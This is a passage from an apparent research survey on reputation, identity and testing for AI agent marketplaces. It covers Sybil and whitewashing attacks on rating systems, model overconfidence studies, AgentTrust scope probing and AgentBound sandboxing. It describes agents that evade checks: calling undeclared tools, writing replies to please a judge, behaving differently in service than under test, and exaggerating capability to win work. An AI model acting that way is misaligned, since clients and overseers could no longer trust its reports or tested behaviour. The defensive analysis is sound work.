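
Accounts funded from the same source may still belong to different people. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency from a large exchange, which pays thousands of customers from the same wallet. Tracing each chain of funding back to its start makes it more likely that strangers' accounts will be grouped together, because many chains presumably begin at an exchange. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders, but they do not describe excluding exchange wallets and report no false-positive rate.

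Xiong and colleagues' own data give some reason to worry that the method flags real customers. On Base, 770 feedback records came with a proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them. Of the 770, 669 cite a payment identifier that leads to a real transaction, so at least 612 of the flagged records do too. Xiong and colleagues take the high share of flagged records as a sign that reviewers can write anything in an unverified field. Some of the reviewers with real transactions may have paid themselves through an escrow service, but others may be real customers whose accounts happen to share a funder.

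The method can also miss attackers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. Since the method ignores funding by contracts, this group shows up only in a separate analysis of behaviour. An attacker could also evade the method by funding each account from a different source.

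These errors don't much affect the main conclusion for BSC. The group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all feedback on the network, and posted 6,295 of those ratings within 24 hours. The group could be an automated rating service rather than a fraud, but its ratings are not 20 independent opinions. The Ethereum figure is less certain because the example group there has only nine reviewers and 90 ratings. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether any client lost money.

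### What the recommendations would do about the ten identities

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is live, so that directories can hide placeholders. They also propose several changes to feedback, which would affect the developer's ten agents in different ways:

| Proposed change | Effect on an agent with nine fake ratings of 100 |
|---|---|
| A fixed scale for each tag | None, because 100 is a valid rating |
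| A limit on ratings per reviewer | None, because each account rated it once |
| A median instead of a mean | The score stays at 100 through the first eight ratings of 0 |
| Proof of a real transaction | The developer can pay itself and lose only fees |
| A cost that rises with influence | The fake ratings become more expensive |
| A limit per funder, with a ban on rating agents from the same funding group | All nine ratings disappear if the accounts share a funder |

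The median does surprisingly badly. It protects an agent that already has many honest ratings, because one extreme rating can't move it. But a new agent's first ratings may all be fake, and later honest ratings then have little effect on the median while they are in the minority. After eight ratings of 0, the ordinary mean would have fallen to 53.

The limit per funder works best in this example, but the developer could get around it by funding the ten accounts with separate withdrawals from a large exchange. The filter would then have to either accept the ten accounts or treat all the exchange's customers as one reviewer. The second option would hurt honest newcomers, since their first few clients might count as one reviewer. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested these changes and leave the effects on new agents to future work.

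### AgentRank-UC and a thousand newcomers

Another approach is to guarantee that newcomers are visible. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, which adapts PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Agents report how often they call each other and how well the calls went. The usage ranks x then satisfy

x = αPᵀx + (1 − α)v

where P contains the share of each agent's calls that goes to every other agent, and v gives each agent a starting share, such as 1/n for n agents. One can imagine a visitor who follows a call with probability α and otherwise jumps to an agent drawn from v. An agent's rank is the share of time the visitor spends there. A similar calculation uses the quality of the calls, and the final rank combines the two.

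The jumps give every newcomer a usage rank of at least (1 − α)/n, so a good agent with no clients can still be found. But each identity gets this minimum, so one person can collect it many times by registering more identities.

Suppose there are 1,000 honest agents and an attacker registers 1,000 more. With α = 0.85, a common value for PageRank, the attacker's agents are guaranteed a combined 7.5% of the usage rank. A single new agent would have been guaranteed only 0.015%. If the attacker's agents call only each other, and the honest agents do the same among themselves, the attacker's share s satisfies

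s = 0.85s + 0.15 × 0.5

which gives s = 0.5, half of the total.

The attacker could also concentrate this rank in one identity. If the other 999 call only that identity, and it calls one of them back, it gets about 23% of all usage rank, compared with 0.05% for an average honest agent.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove an upper limit on the usage share of such groups, but it is loose, at 92.5% in this case. They also prove that inflated usage cannot give the group the whole combined rank, assuming that collusion does not raise its competence share. But competence is calculated from what callers report, and the attacker's agents can report perfect results for each other.

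The evidence comes from simulations with 100 agents, including a colluding group of 5 to 10. AgentRank-UC gave this group much less rank than a ranking by usage alone did. But the simulation drew the result of every call from the agent's real ability, so the colluders inflated the number of calls but never lied about the quality of those calls.

The proposal also lets an operator audit a random 1–5% of the reported relationships, give verified agents a larger starting share, and phase in a new identity's influence over several reporting periods. These defences would make the thousand identities less useful, but they would also reduce what the guarantee offers an honest newcomer without credentials. Such a newcomer would have to wait or find someone to verify it.

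### RepuLink and endorsers who share the blame

RepuLink, the system in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, limits how much starting reputation an endorser can give a newcomer. Each endorser passes on part of its own reputation, divided among all the agents it endorses, so vouching for a hundred strangers gives each of them very little. A thousand new identities that endorse only each other start with no reputation, because none has any to pass on.

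If an agent later receives complaints, its endorsers lose reputation too, and so do their own endorsers, with the penalty shrinking at each step. Good feedback produces rewards in the same way. This gives endorsers a reason to examine an agent before vouching for it, an incentive that AgentMesh's unsigned endorsements lack.

The formulas add up complaints and praise without weighting them by the reputation of whoever gives them. Ten throwaway accounts could therefore complain about an honest newcomer and lower its endorsers' reputation, which would make sensible endorsers reluctant to help strangers. A ring of identities that endorse and praise each other could also earn rewards, even though it started from zero.

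*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* reports that RepuLink outperformed five earlier trust models on four measures, using real-world data. The earlier models pass trust from rater to rated agent but do not hold endorsers responsible. RepuLink offers less to an agent without contacts than AgentRank-UC does, because a newcomer that nobody endorses starts at zero.

### Anduin and the price of a rating

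*Anduin* relies on payments instead of feedback. If a hospital has so far paid only a translation service, payments to a coding agent count only when they come from other buyers of the translation service.

The developer's ten agents would not get a rating from the hospital, however much they paid each other. To get one, one of the developer's accounts would have to pay the translation service real money. The rating cannot exceed the total that the developer's accounts spend at providers the hospital already uses, however many accounts there are. The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of those providers and has no honest customers, so it would not cover a tool like postmark-mcp, which had real users before it turned malicious.

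Anduin was tested on x402 payments from 16 blockchains. The full dataset has 66.1 million payments, worth only $6.1 million in total. The tests covered 813 buyers who later tried a provider new to them. The best version of Anduin ranked that provider first for 22.8% of these buyers. Ordinary collaborative filtering, which counts how many similar buyers use a provider, did so for 23.2%.

Anduin was much harder to manipulate. Reaching first place on all 813 buyers' lists would cost an attacker $8,259, compared with $358 under collaborative filtering. The higher figure is 20% of what those buyers had spent. Targeting only the largest buyer's list would cost $291, about 2% of that buyer's spending.

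These tests measure which provider a buyer chose next, not whether that provider did good work. They also left out providers with fewer than two buyers, so they give little evidence about new providers, which start unrated. New buyers see no ratings because they have no payments to compare.

An honest newcomer could get its first rating the way an attacker would, by opening a buyer's account, spending money at established providers and then paying itself. The rating buyers saw would reflect this spending, even if the agent had never done a job.

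## Why cheap identities make newcomers pay

The fake reviewers on ERC-8004 used many identities at once. A dishonest agent can also use identities one after another. It cheats its clients, drops the identity with the bad record and registers a new one. This is called whitewashing, and it benefits the agent whenever clients treat a newcomer better than a known cheat. An AgentMesh agent whose score had fallen to 300 could start again at 500 if nothing linked the new identity to the old one.

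*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) repeats the usual conclusion that where new names are easy to get, others have to distrust newcomers until they have proved themselves, and that this leaves society worse off. The conclusion comes from *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), which proved it for a simple game.

### A game with free name changes

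The players meet in random pairs, period after period. Each one either cooperates or cheats, and gets these points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

After every period, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves for reasons unrelated to the game, and newcomers take their places. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. But a player can take a new name for free, and then nobody can tell that player from a real newcomer.

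If names were permanent, a rule of cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous period would keep all players honest. A player who cheats gains one point now and loses two in the next period if it is still in the game. When 10% of players leave each period, the expected loss is 1.8 points, which is more than the gain. If players can change names freely, the cheater returns as a newcomer, everyone cooperates with it, and it avoids the loss.

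Mistreating newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated would, in theory, spare honest newcomers, but players sometimes cheat by mistake, for example because a connection fails. If 1,000 players each make a mistake in 1% of periods, only about one period in 23,000 passes without a mistake, so newcomers would almost always suffer.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to cooperate with veterans, who sometimes cheat them in return. With α = 0.1, veterans have to do this in about 58% of periods to make a name change unprofitable. The average payoff per period is then

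1 − α/(2 − α) ≈ 0.947

or about 5% less than under full cooperation.

They also prove that no equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, can do noticeably better when the population is large and mistakes are rare. To deter cheating, veterans must on average earn much more than newcomers. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for veterans to take from newcomers. Each time one does, the newcomer loses two points and the veteran gains one, so the gap widens by three points while their combined total falls by only one.

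In practice, newcomers' dues are usually milder. A new eBay seller may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers who traded *Magic* cards online had to send their own card first.

The small first jobs that Tomašev and colleagues recommend can show how skilled an agent is. A hospital that gives an unknown agent 20 records to code, for example, learns how well it codes. Friedman and Resnick's game leaves out this benefit, because reputation in the game only motivates players. Their point that a slow start is less efficient than dues paid to veterans may therefore count less against small first jobs than it seems to.

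### How long the dues must last

A simplified version, which is an illustration and not Friedman and Resnick's own model, shows what determines the length of the dues. An established agent earns v per period, and a newcomer earns nothing for k periods. Cheating brings a one-time gain g, and a new identity costs c. The discount factor d, a number below 1, expresses how much less a payment is worth for each period that the agent's owner has to wait. Honesty pays if

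g ≤ c + v(d + d² + … + dᵏ)

The right side is what a cheat loses, namely the price of a new identity and the income it misses while it pays dues again. Suppose v = 10, d = 0.9, c = 0 and g = 30:

| Unpaid periods (k) | Income lost by starting again |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 24.4 |
| 4 | **31.0** |

Deterring cheating takes four periods of dues. If the agent also deposits a stake of 15 and forfeits it when it cheats, the lost income has to reach only 15, which takes two periods. Longer dues increase the penalty, but never beyond the cheat's entire future income, which is worth 90 here. If an agent could steal more than that, the client needs some other protection.

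Honest entrants pay the dues too. Without dues, an honest agent's income would be worth 100 on the day it enters. Four unpaid periods cost it 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.3 = 34.4, more than a third of the total. An agent built for a four-period project would earn nothing, so it would probably not enter.

With the stake, the honest agent loses only 19 in unpaid work, but it must lock up 15. If that money could have earned 1% per period elsewhere, the lock-up costs another 1.5 over the agent's life. At 10%, it costs another 15, and the honest agent saves almost nothing compared with four periods of dues.

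Dues also give a newcomer's first clients little protection. A newcomer that cheats in its first period and starts again delays its future income by just one period, which costs it 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.6. Longer dues weaken that protection, because they delay the income further. Clients therefore have to keep first jobs small enough that a newcomer could steal less than 6.6.

### Entry fees and identifiers issued once

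A market can also collect the dues as an entry fee. If it shares the fees among existing players, the money is not wasted. But some players may then stay only to collect their share. Those who expect to leave soon may also never recover the fee.

Fees also favour the rich. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten periods on average, so honest play earns about 10 points, and wealthy players value money at only 1% of what poor players do. A fee high enough to stop a wealthy player from cheating for a one-point gain would be worth more than 100 points to a poor player, who would therefore never enter. A fee low enough for poor players would not stop wealthy players from cheating and paying to enter again.

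Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that an intermediary issues only once per person. They use the analogy of an envelope to explain how this could work without revealing who uses which identifier. Alice writes her new identifier on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not had an identifier before and signs the outside too, so its signature copies through to the sheet. Alice then opens the envelope and has a certified identifier that the intermediary has never seen. The digital equivalent is a blind signature. Alice should wait a random time before using the identifier, since the intermediary could otherwise guess that the newest identifier belongs to the latest applicant.

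A player may still use an ordinary name, but others will refuse to cooperate with it. A cheat therefore cannot return on good terms, and honest newcomers no longer have to pay dues. In the illustration, the schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Cost to an established agent that cheats | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Free identities, no dues | 0 | 0 |
| Four unpaid periods | 31.0 | 34.4 |
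| Two unpaid periods and a stake of 15, with a lock-up cost of 1% per period | 32.1 | 20.5 |
| Entry fee of 30, not shared out | 30 | 30 |
| One identifier per person | 90 | 0 |

The last row looks best by far, but it assumes that somebody can check that each identity belongs to a different person, and that people do not lend their identities to others. Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. Someone who needed money might be less reluctant.

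The intermediary also has to decide how widely an identifier applies. It could cover one category of eBay auctions, all of eBay, or every auction site. A wider scope makes a bad record harder to escape but lets others connect activities that a person wants to keep apart, such as selling sex toys and selling children's toys. The same trade-off applies to AI agents. If each registry issued its own identifiers, an agent expelled from one could start afresh in another.

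### When a good record makes cheating more tempting

The illustration keeps an agent's income and its gain from cheating fixed, but both usually grow with reputation. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this case in *Tempting the Agent*. In their model, reputation has a level, which reflects how good the agent's ratings are, and a maturity, which reflects how much evidence supports them. An agent gets more business as either one rises.

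In each period the agent can work honestly, earning a fee f on every dollar of business and choosing how much effort to spend on quality. Or it can cheat once, keep a share θ of the money clients have entrusted to it, pay a re-entry cost, and continue with a damaged reputation or a new identity.

A simplified example uses two of their baseline values, a 6% fee and a 70% share that the agent can steal. It adds a discount factor of 0.9 and a re-entry cost of $500, and ignores what the agent might earn after cheating:

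| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $600 | $200 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | **$6,500** |
| $10,000, with a 20% stake | $5,400 | $4,500 |

The small agent stays honest, but the one that clients trust with ten times as much money does better by stealing it. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputation changes slowly and there is no stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

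θ > f/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9, the threshold is 0.6, and the agent in the example exceeds it. With d = 0.95, the threshold is 1.2, which no thief can reach because θ cannot exceed 1. Reputation alone may therefore keep a patient owner honest but not one who wants money soon.

The last row of the table adds a stake in proportion to the agent's business. The agent deposits $2,000, which it loses if it cheats. Locking up the money costs 3% per period in this example, so the stake reduces the value of honest work as well as theft, but honest work now pays better. A newcomer has little business at first, so its stake is small.

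If the cost of the lock-up exceeds 1 − d per period (10% here), a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot of business. Under the model's assumptions, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat, at least when reputation changes very slowly. One of those assumptions is that locking up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business. The paper leaves larger stakes, which could make honest work unprofitable, to future research.

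Stakes have a second drawback. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never leads an agent that stays honest to put in more effort, and may lead it to put in less, because the stake makes extra business worth less to it. A hospital that demanded large stakes might see less fraud but more coding errors.

They also solved the full model numerically and compared two consequences of cheating. Having to start again with a new identity generally deterred cheating in more situations than keeping the old identity with a worse rating. This does not refute the worry about whitewashing, because newcomers in these calculations start at 0.01 on both scales, which makes a new identity nearly worthless. A new identity would be worth much more to a cheat in a market that started newcomers halfway up the scale.

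All of these results are theoretical and use assumed numbers rather than market measurements. In the model, every agent that cheats loses its stake, and no other agent does.

### AgentValve's fee for limited starting trust

*AgentValve* ties the price of entry to the harm a newcomer can do. It records trust as links between agents, and each link has a capacity in money. A client can pay a provider only if a chain of links from one to the other has enough free capacity. A newcomer has no links, so it buys one from a TrustRoot, a participant that the designers assume to be honest.

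Suppose a new contract reviewer pays a fee of $20. If the TrustRoot's budget allows it, the reviewer gets a link with a capacity of $20, without individual approval. Its first client pays $20 for a review, and the software reserves the capacity until the client gives feedback. If the client is satisfied, the software frees the capacity and adds a direct link worth $20 from the client to the reviewer. If the client complains, the reserved capacity is permanently lost.

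A reviewer that cheats this client has taken $20 and spent $20. Registering again does not help, because the reviewer must pay the fee again for each new identity. In the illustration's terms, c equals g for a newcomer. Registration alone costs only about 3 to 13 cents at the network prices the paper assumes, which would hardly deter anyone.

The tests placed up to 10,000 fake identities behind a fixed amount of trust from honest agents, and the amount that honest agents could lose at any one time did not increase. Under two simpler rules, which counted positive ratings or totaled reported sales, it rose 10,000-fold. The first result follows from the design, because fake identities cannot create trust on behalf of honest agents, so the tests mainly confirm that the software does what the proof requires.

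It is less clear that enough honest payments would get through. The team built a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026. They tested 100 sample payments of at most about $12 each, and 44 had no route with enough capacity. Another 6 failed under the loosest route limits the team reports. Nearly all payments succeeded in denser artificial networks, but a new market would probably look more like the sparse Ethereum network.

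A malicious client can also complain about good work. It could wipe out the reviewer's whole starting capacity this way, but only by paying the reviewer $20. On longer routes, its complaint destroys capacity on every link. The paper proves that for each dollar attackers have paid to honest agents, they can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents, where H is the maximum number of links in a route. If routes can have up to ten links, the limit is nine dollars for each dollar paid.

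The limit caps losses at any one moment, not the total over time. If a client does not notice a bad review before the feedback deadline, the software treats the silence as neutral and frees the capacity. The reviewer can then sell another bad review on the same $20 of trust, and can do this repeatedly.

### Judging misconduct and naming a principal

Friedman and Resnick note that a forfeitable deposit, unlike an entry fee, needs a central authority to decide when a player has misbehaved. Blockchain systems can divide this role among several parties but cannot remove it. In ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for paid jobs, an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client, so both have to trust the evaluator.

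In the illustration, the stake of 15 reduced the dues from four periods to two because the cheat always lost it. If the judge can prove only half of all cases of cheating, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and newcomers need a third unpaid period. If the judge sometimes punishes honest agents by mistake, the stake becomes another cost of entry for them.

Misconduct would be hard to prove in many of the cases described so far. A wrong billing code may be fraud, incompetence or a reasonable difference of opinion. A client may see nothing wrong with the work of an agent that secretly copies its contracts. The stake would also have to stay locked long enough for somebody to discover any misconduct, which makes it more expensive for honest agents.

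A known legal principal makes some of this easier, because a client can sue a company even after the company's agent has disappeared. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's protocol identity, such as its number in a registry, from its economic identity, the person or company that bears the consequences. ERC-8004 provides only a protocol identity, so an agent can have a permanent public history and an owner whom nobody can find.

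Requiring agents to name their owners can also harm people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Friedman and Resnick mention whistle-blowers, political dissidents and members of online support groups for people with AIDS. An agent that orders medicine or legal advice for such a person would expose them if every seller could see its owner. Identifiers issued once per person would protect them better, but an owner could then be excluded but not sued, unless somebody kept a way to reveal the name.

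### Agents that can be copied

Each of Friedman and Resnick's players uses one name at a time, but the owner of an agent can run a hundred copies under a hundred names. This weakens some kinds of dues. Suppose an owner has enough business for only one agent but registers a spare identity in advance. The spare serves its unpaid periods while the main agent earns its usual 10. When the main agent cheats, the spare can take over at once, and the owner loses hardly any income.

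Waiting periods, like ClawHub's one-week rule for new accounts, therefore deter very little. A fee or stake for each identity works better, since an owner with a hundred copies has to pay a hundred times. Requiring newcomers to do real work without pay may also help, as long as it uses some of the owner's computing time.

The game also assumes that a name stays with one player. But owners can transfer ERC-8004 identities, so a cheat could buy an established one and skip the dues. The seller would presumably charge for the dues the buyer avoids, which would preserve some of the deterrent, but clients would still be relying on a record that someone else earned.

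Some of the proof's other assumptions fit agents better than others. Agents do make occasional mistakes, as the proof requires. Friedman and Resnick also assume an accurate public history, which is much harder to find, given how many ratings on ERC-8004 may be fake. Their players care about their own future points, but a copy of a program loses nothing when its owner deletes it, so a penalty has no effect unless it reaches the owner.

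Issuing one identifier per principal would deal with copies most directly, because all of a company's copies would share one record. But someone would have to stop people from setting up new companies just to get new identifiers.

Even then, the identifier would only remove the dues that exist to deter whitewashing, and clients would still have to test a newcomer's competence.

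## Testing and confining agents with AgentTrust and AgentBound

If a client asks a new agent how likely it is to do a job well, the answer may be wrong even if the agent isn't trying to deceive, because language models are poor judges of their own abilities. Red Hat's AgentTrust therefore tests whether agents behave as described in their manifests. AgentBound, a framework for MCP servers, instead blocks any access that a server has not declared.

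### How well models predict their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. The instructions warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a serious mistake. The models then attempted the tasks. All had overestimated their success rates, but most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

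In a second experiment, the models were offered nine contracts one at a time and could accept or decline each, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for a wrong one. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 saw the results of its earlier contracts but hardly changed its behaviour, and it roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit, though its estimates of its chances of success stayed too high. The models' choices were mostly reasonable given their estimates, so their losses came from errors in those estimates.

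These two experiments ran without hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved a task before predicting the result. A third experiment used longer software tasks and included reasoning models, which predicted their success no better than the other models did.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished solution. The last two columns give the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

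| Model | Predicted success, after the work | Actual success | Ranking, before the work | Ranking, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution did not improve the ranking and may have made it worse, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. When they told the reviewer to look for bugs first, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. Asking several models helped little. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

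The problem persists in newer models. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13 that were badly stated or already solved. For the other 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Part of this gap probably comes from the selection, because choosing problems with high estimates also favours those whose estimates are too high. But the same selection happens when a publisher lets an agent list its own skills.

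The estimates still contained some information. The model solved 23.5% of the problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 7.1% of the rest. An orchestrator could use such estimates to decide which of an agent's skills to try first, but not whether the agent is good enough.

The pattern also appears in medical work. In *READY or Not* (2026), agents were right 85.6% of the time when they answered "yes" and 33.6% of the time when they called a case medically ambiguous. Their average confidence fell only from 89.4% to 79.7%.

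A client that knew how an agent's earlier estimates had turned out could correct for overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction removed almost all of the average error in GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates. But a new agent has no earlier results to base a correction on. The correction also can't improve how the estimates rank tasks, so the corrected estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex would be close to 35% for nearly every task.

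Publishers could train their models to judge their own abilities better. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, taught six small open models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. Instructions alone did not make the choice reliable. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct choices, raised one model's score for choosing on mathematics problems from 0.51 to 0.80 (1 is perfect) without reducing its ability to solve them. A simpler method, which trained the same model to repeat the right choice for each problem, left it with 13% of that ability. A manifest doesn't show whether training has improved a model's judgment or damaged its ability to solve problems, so a client would have to test for both.

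Agents that compete for work also have a commercial reason to exaggerate. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that choosing agents by self-reported quality steers work towards the most dishonest ones. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for finding risks in companies' multi-agent systems, treats attested capability and calibrated confidence as separate requirements for assigning work by bids. An orchestrator cannot tell whether an agent that reports "77%" is sincerely mistaken or exaggerating to win work, but it can test the agent.

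### How AgentTrust tests a declared capability

AgentTrust, which Red Hat described in August 2026, reads an agent's card and generates test requests, or probes, from it. In Red Hat's example, a weather agent declares one skill, looking up current conditions in cities. Some probes fall within that skill, such as a question about the weather in Paris. Others are clearly outside it, such as a request to schedule a meeting, and the agent should refuse them. The most useful probes are near misses, such as a question about how much snow Boston had last winter, which is about weather but requires historical data.

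A language-model judge then rates each reply from 0 to 1 for how well the agent kept to its declared scope. If the tester can see inside the agent, AgentTrust also reads the run-time trace, a log of the tools the agent called. It builds a baseline from the tools that the agent uses for requests within its scope, and a judge checks whether each of these tools fits a declared skill. The trace can lower the score from the text:

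| What the trace contains | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | The judge's rating stands |
| A declared tool, used for a request outside the scope | The probe loses half its score |
| No tool call, where the agent normally uses a tool | The probe scores 0 |
| A tool that does not fit any declared skill | The agent's entire trust score becomes 0 |

The third row covers an agent that describes Tokyo's climate from memory when asked about the current weather there. The last row can expose an agent that calls an undeclared tool and then politely refuses the request, which would score high if only its reply were judged. AgentTrust ignores failed tool calls because an outage at a weather service, for example, is not the agent's fault.

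The penalty for an undeclared tool is severe. In Wu and colleagues' study of ClawHub, most differences between what skills declared and what they contained looked like oversights, so many honest publishers might score zero until they correct their manifests.

The evidence for AgentTrust is thin. Red Hat illustrates each kind of violation with the weather agent but does not report how many agents it tested, how many violations it found or how often the judge was wrong. It says violations cluster around near misses but gives no counts. The claim seems plausible, but near misses are also the hardest cases to judge. For example, the sample card has the tag "forecast", but the skill's description covers only current conditions, so it is unclear whether the agent should answer a question about tomorrow.

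Red Hat acknowledges several limits. The judge and the agent may share blind spots, and a dishonest agent might write replies that appeal to the judge. An agent with dozens of tools may use some so rarely that they never enter the baseline. The tests cover single requests, not long conversations.

Another limit is that a company can usually get the trace only for its own agents. A2A lets a remote agent keep its tools private, so a client testing an unfamiliar agent would normally see only its replies. If the agent supplied a trace, the client would have to trust that it was complete.

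AgentTrust also measures whether an agent stays within its declared role more than whether it does the job well. The untested medical-coding chatbot could score highly by accepting discharge summaries and refusing to book meetings, even if its codes were wrong, unless the judge knew the right ones. To check the codes, the hospital would need test records with known correct codes.

### What a clean test record proves

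Suppose the hospital gives the agent 100 such records and finds no errors. If the agent's true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The hospital can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is therefore where

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

An agent that passes all 100 tests could thus still have a failure rate of about 3%, or 300 wrong records in every 10,000. Zhou's limit for replayed tasks uses the same formula with 99% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

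| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one bad batch costs a hospital 50 times what a good one saves, the hospital needs an agent that fails less than about 2% of the time, so a candidate would have to pass 149 tests without a failure. At 15 minutes per test, a clerk would spend about 37 hours checking a single candidate.

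Demanding a perfect score also rejects many good agents. An agent whose true failure rate is half the limit has only about a 22% chance of passing, whichever row of the table the client chooses. The client can allow some failures, but this raises the limit to about 4.7% for one failure in 100 tests and about 6.2% for two. These figures come from the exact method of Clopper and Pearson, which Barkan and colleagues also use for part of their contract experiment.

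The test is even weaker when an owner can easily create new identities for an agent. An agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests. If its owner can enter it under 20 names, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%.

The calculation also requires the tests to be a random sample of the real work. A hundred summaries by the same doctor may all contain the same easy phrasing, so the hospital learns less from them than from a hundred by different doctors. AgentTrust's probes are not a random sample either, since software writes them to explore the edges of a skill. They can reveal a problem, but passing them does not set a numerical limit on failures in ordinary use.

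Even a perfect sample measures only the agent's behaviour during the test. If the agent behaves differently in service, the 3% limit does not apply there, and a larger test would only tighten the limit on its test behaviour. An honest agent may also change after the test because its publisher has updated the model. Screening a card's text leaves a similar gap. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that SecCard does not check what a provider does once it starts work.

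Checking a random sample of delivered work avoids part of this problem because the client measures the service itself. But it detects a change only after some bad work has arrived, which is a reason to combine it with the graduated authority that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

### How AgentBound writes a permission manifest

A permission claim does not always need a test, because a client can make it binding. AgentBound does this for MCP servers that run on the client's own machine. *AgentBound* describes a manifest format with fewer than 20 permissions, such as reading files, contacting other computers or using the camera. The team started from 16 uses of agents in published research, matched each to Android's app permissions, and adapted the result to desktop computers. A simplified, invented manifest for the "Daily Wallpaper" tool from *ETDI* might be:

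```json
{
  "description": "Downloads a new wallpaper every day.",
  "permissions": [
    "mcp.ac.network.client",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

Few publishers have written such manifests, so AgentBound includes a program that drafts them. A small language model reads the server's source code and documentation five times, each time listing the permissions the server seems to need and a reason for each. A stronger model compares the five drafts with the code and merges them into one manifest. Fixed checks reject any permission not in the vocabulary.

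The team generated manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers, once with AgentBound's vocabulary and once with Android's. The two rounds cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest. The most common permissions were network access (83.1% of servers), reading environment variables (79.6%), reading files (74.1%) and writing files (49.3%). Environment variables often hold passwords and keys.

To check the results, the team sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. Seventeen accepted the manifest as correct, four rejected it, four were still discussing it, and 71 did not reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore 17 out of 21. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 95%, or outside that range if developers who replied differ from those who didn't.

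Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each, and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions matched on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries (96.4%), but only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. The entry-level figure is high partly because it is easy to agree that a server does not need a camera or Bluetooth.

Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions that the generated manifest had left out. An honest server fails when it needs a permission that its manifest omits. The paper reports that the generated manifests included 96% of the permissions in the handwritten versions, but 23 omissions would then be 4% of about 575 permissions, or 12 per server. That seems too many, since only three permissions appear in more than half of the generated manifests. The true share is probably lower than 96%.

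### How AgentBound blocks undeclared access

AgentBound runs each server in a container, a closed environment that starts with no access to the user's files or network. A permission in the manifest only allows the server to request access, and the user then approves a specific folder or web address. The container receives that folder, and a firewall blocks all other addresses. If the server requests a kind of access that is missing from its manifest, AgentBound stops it.

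The current version enforces limits on files, environment variables and network addresses. Access to a camera or microphone is still all or nothing, and finer control over these devices, the clipboard and location data would need another program. The container also has to be secure, since an attacker who breaks out of it escapes all these limits.

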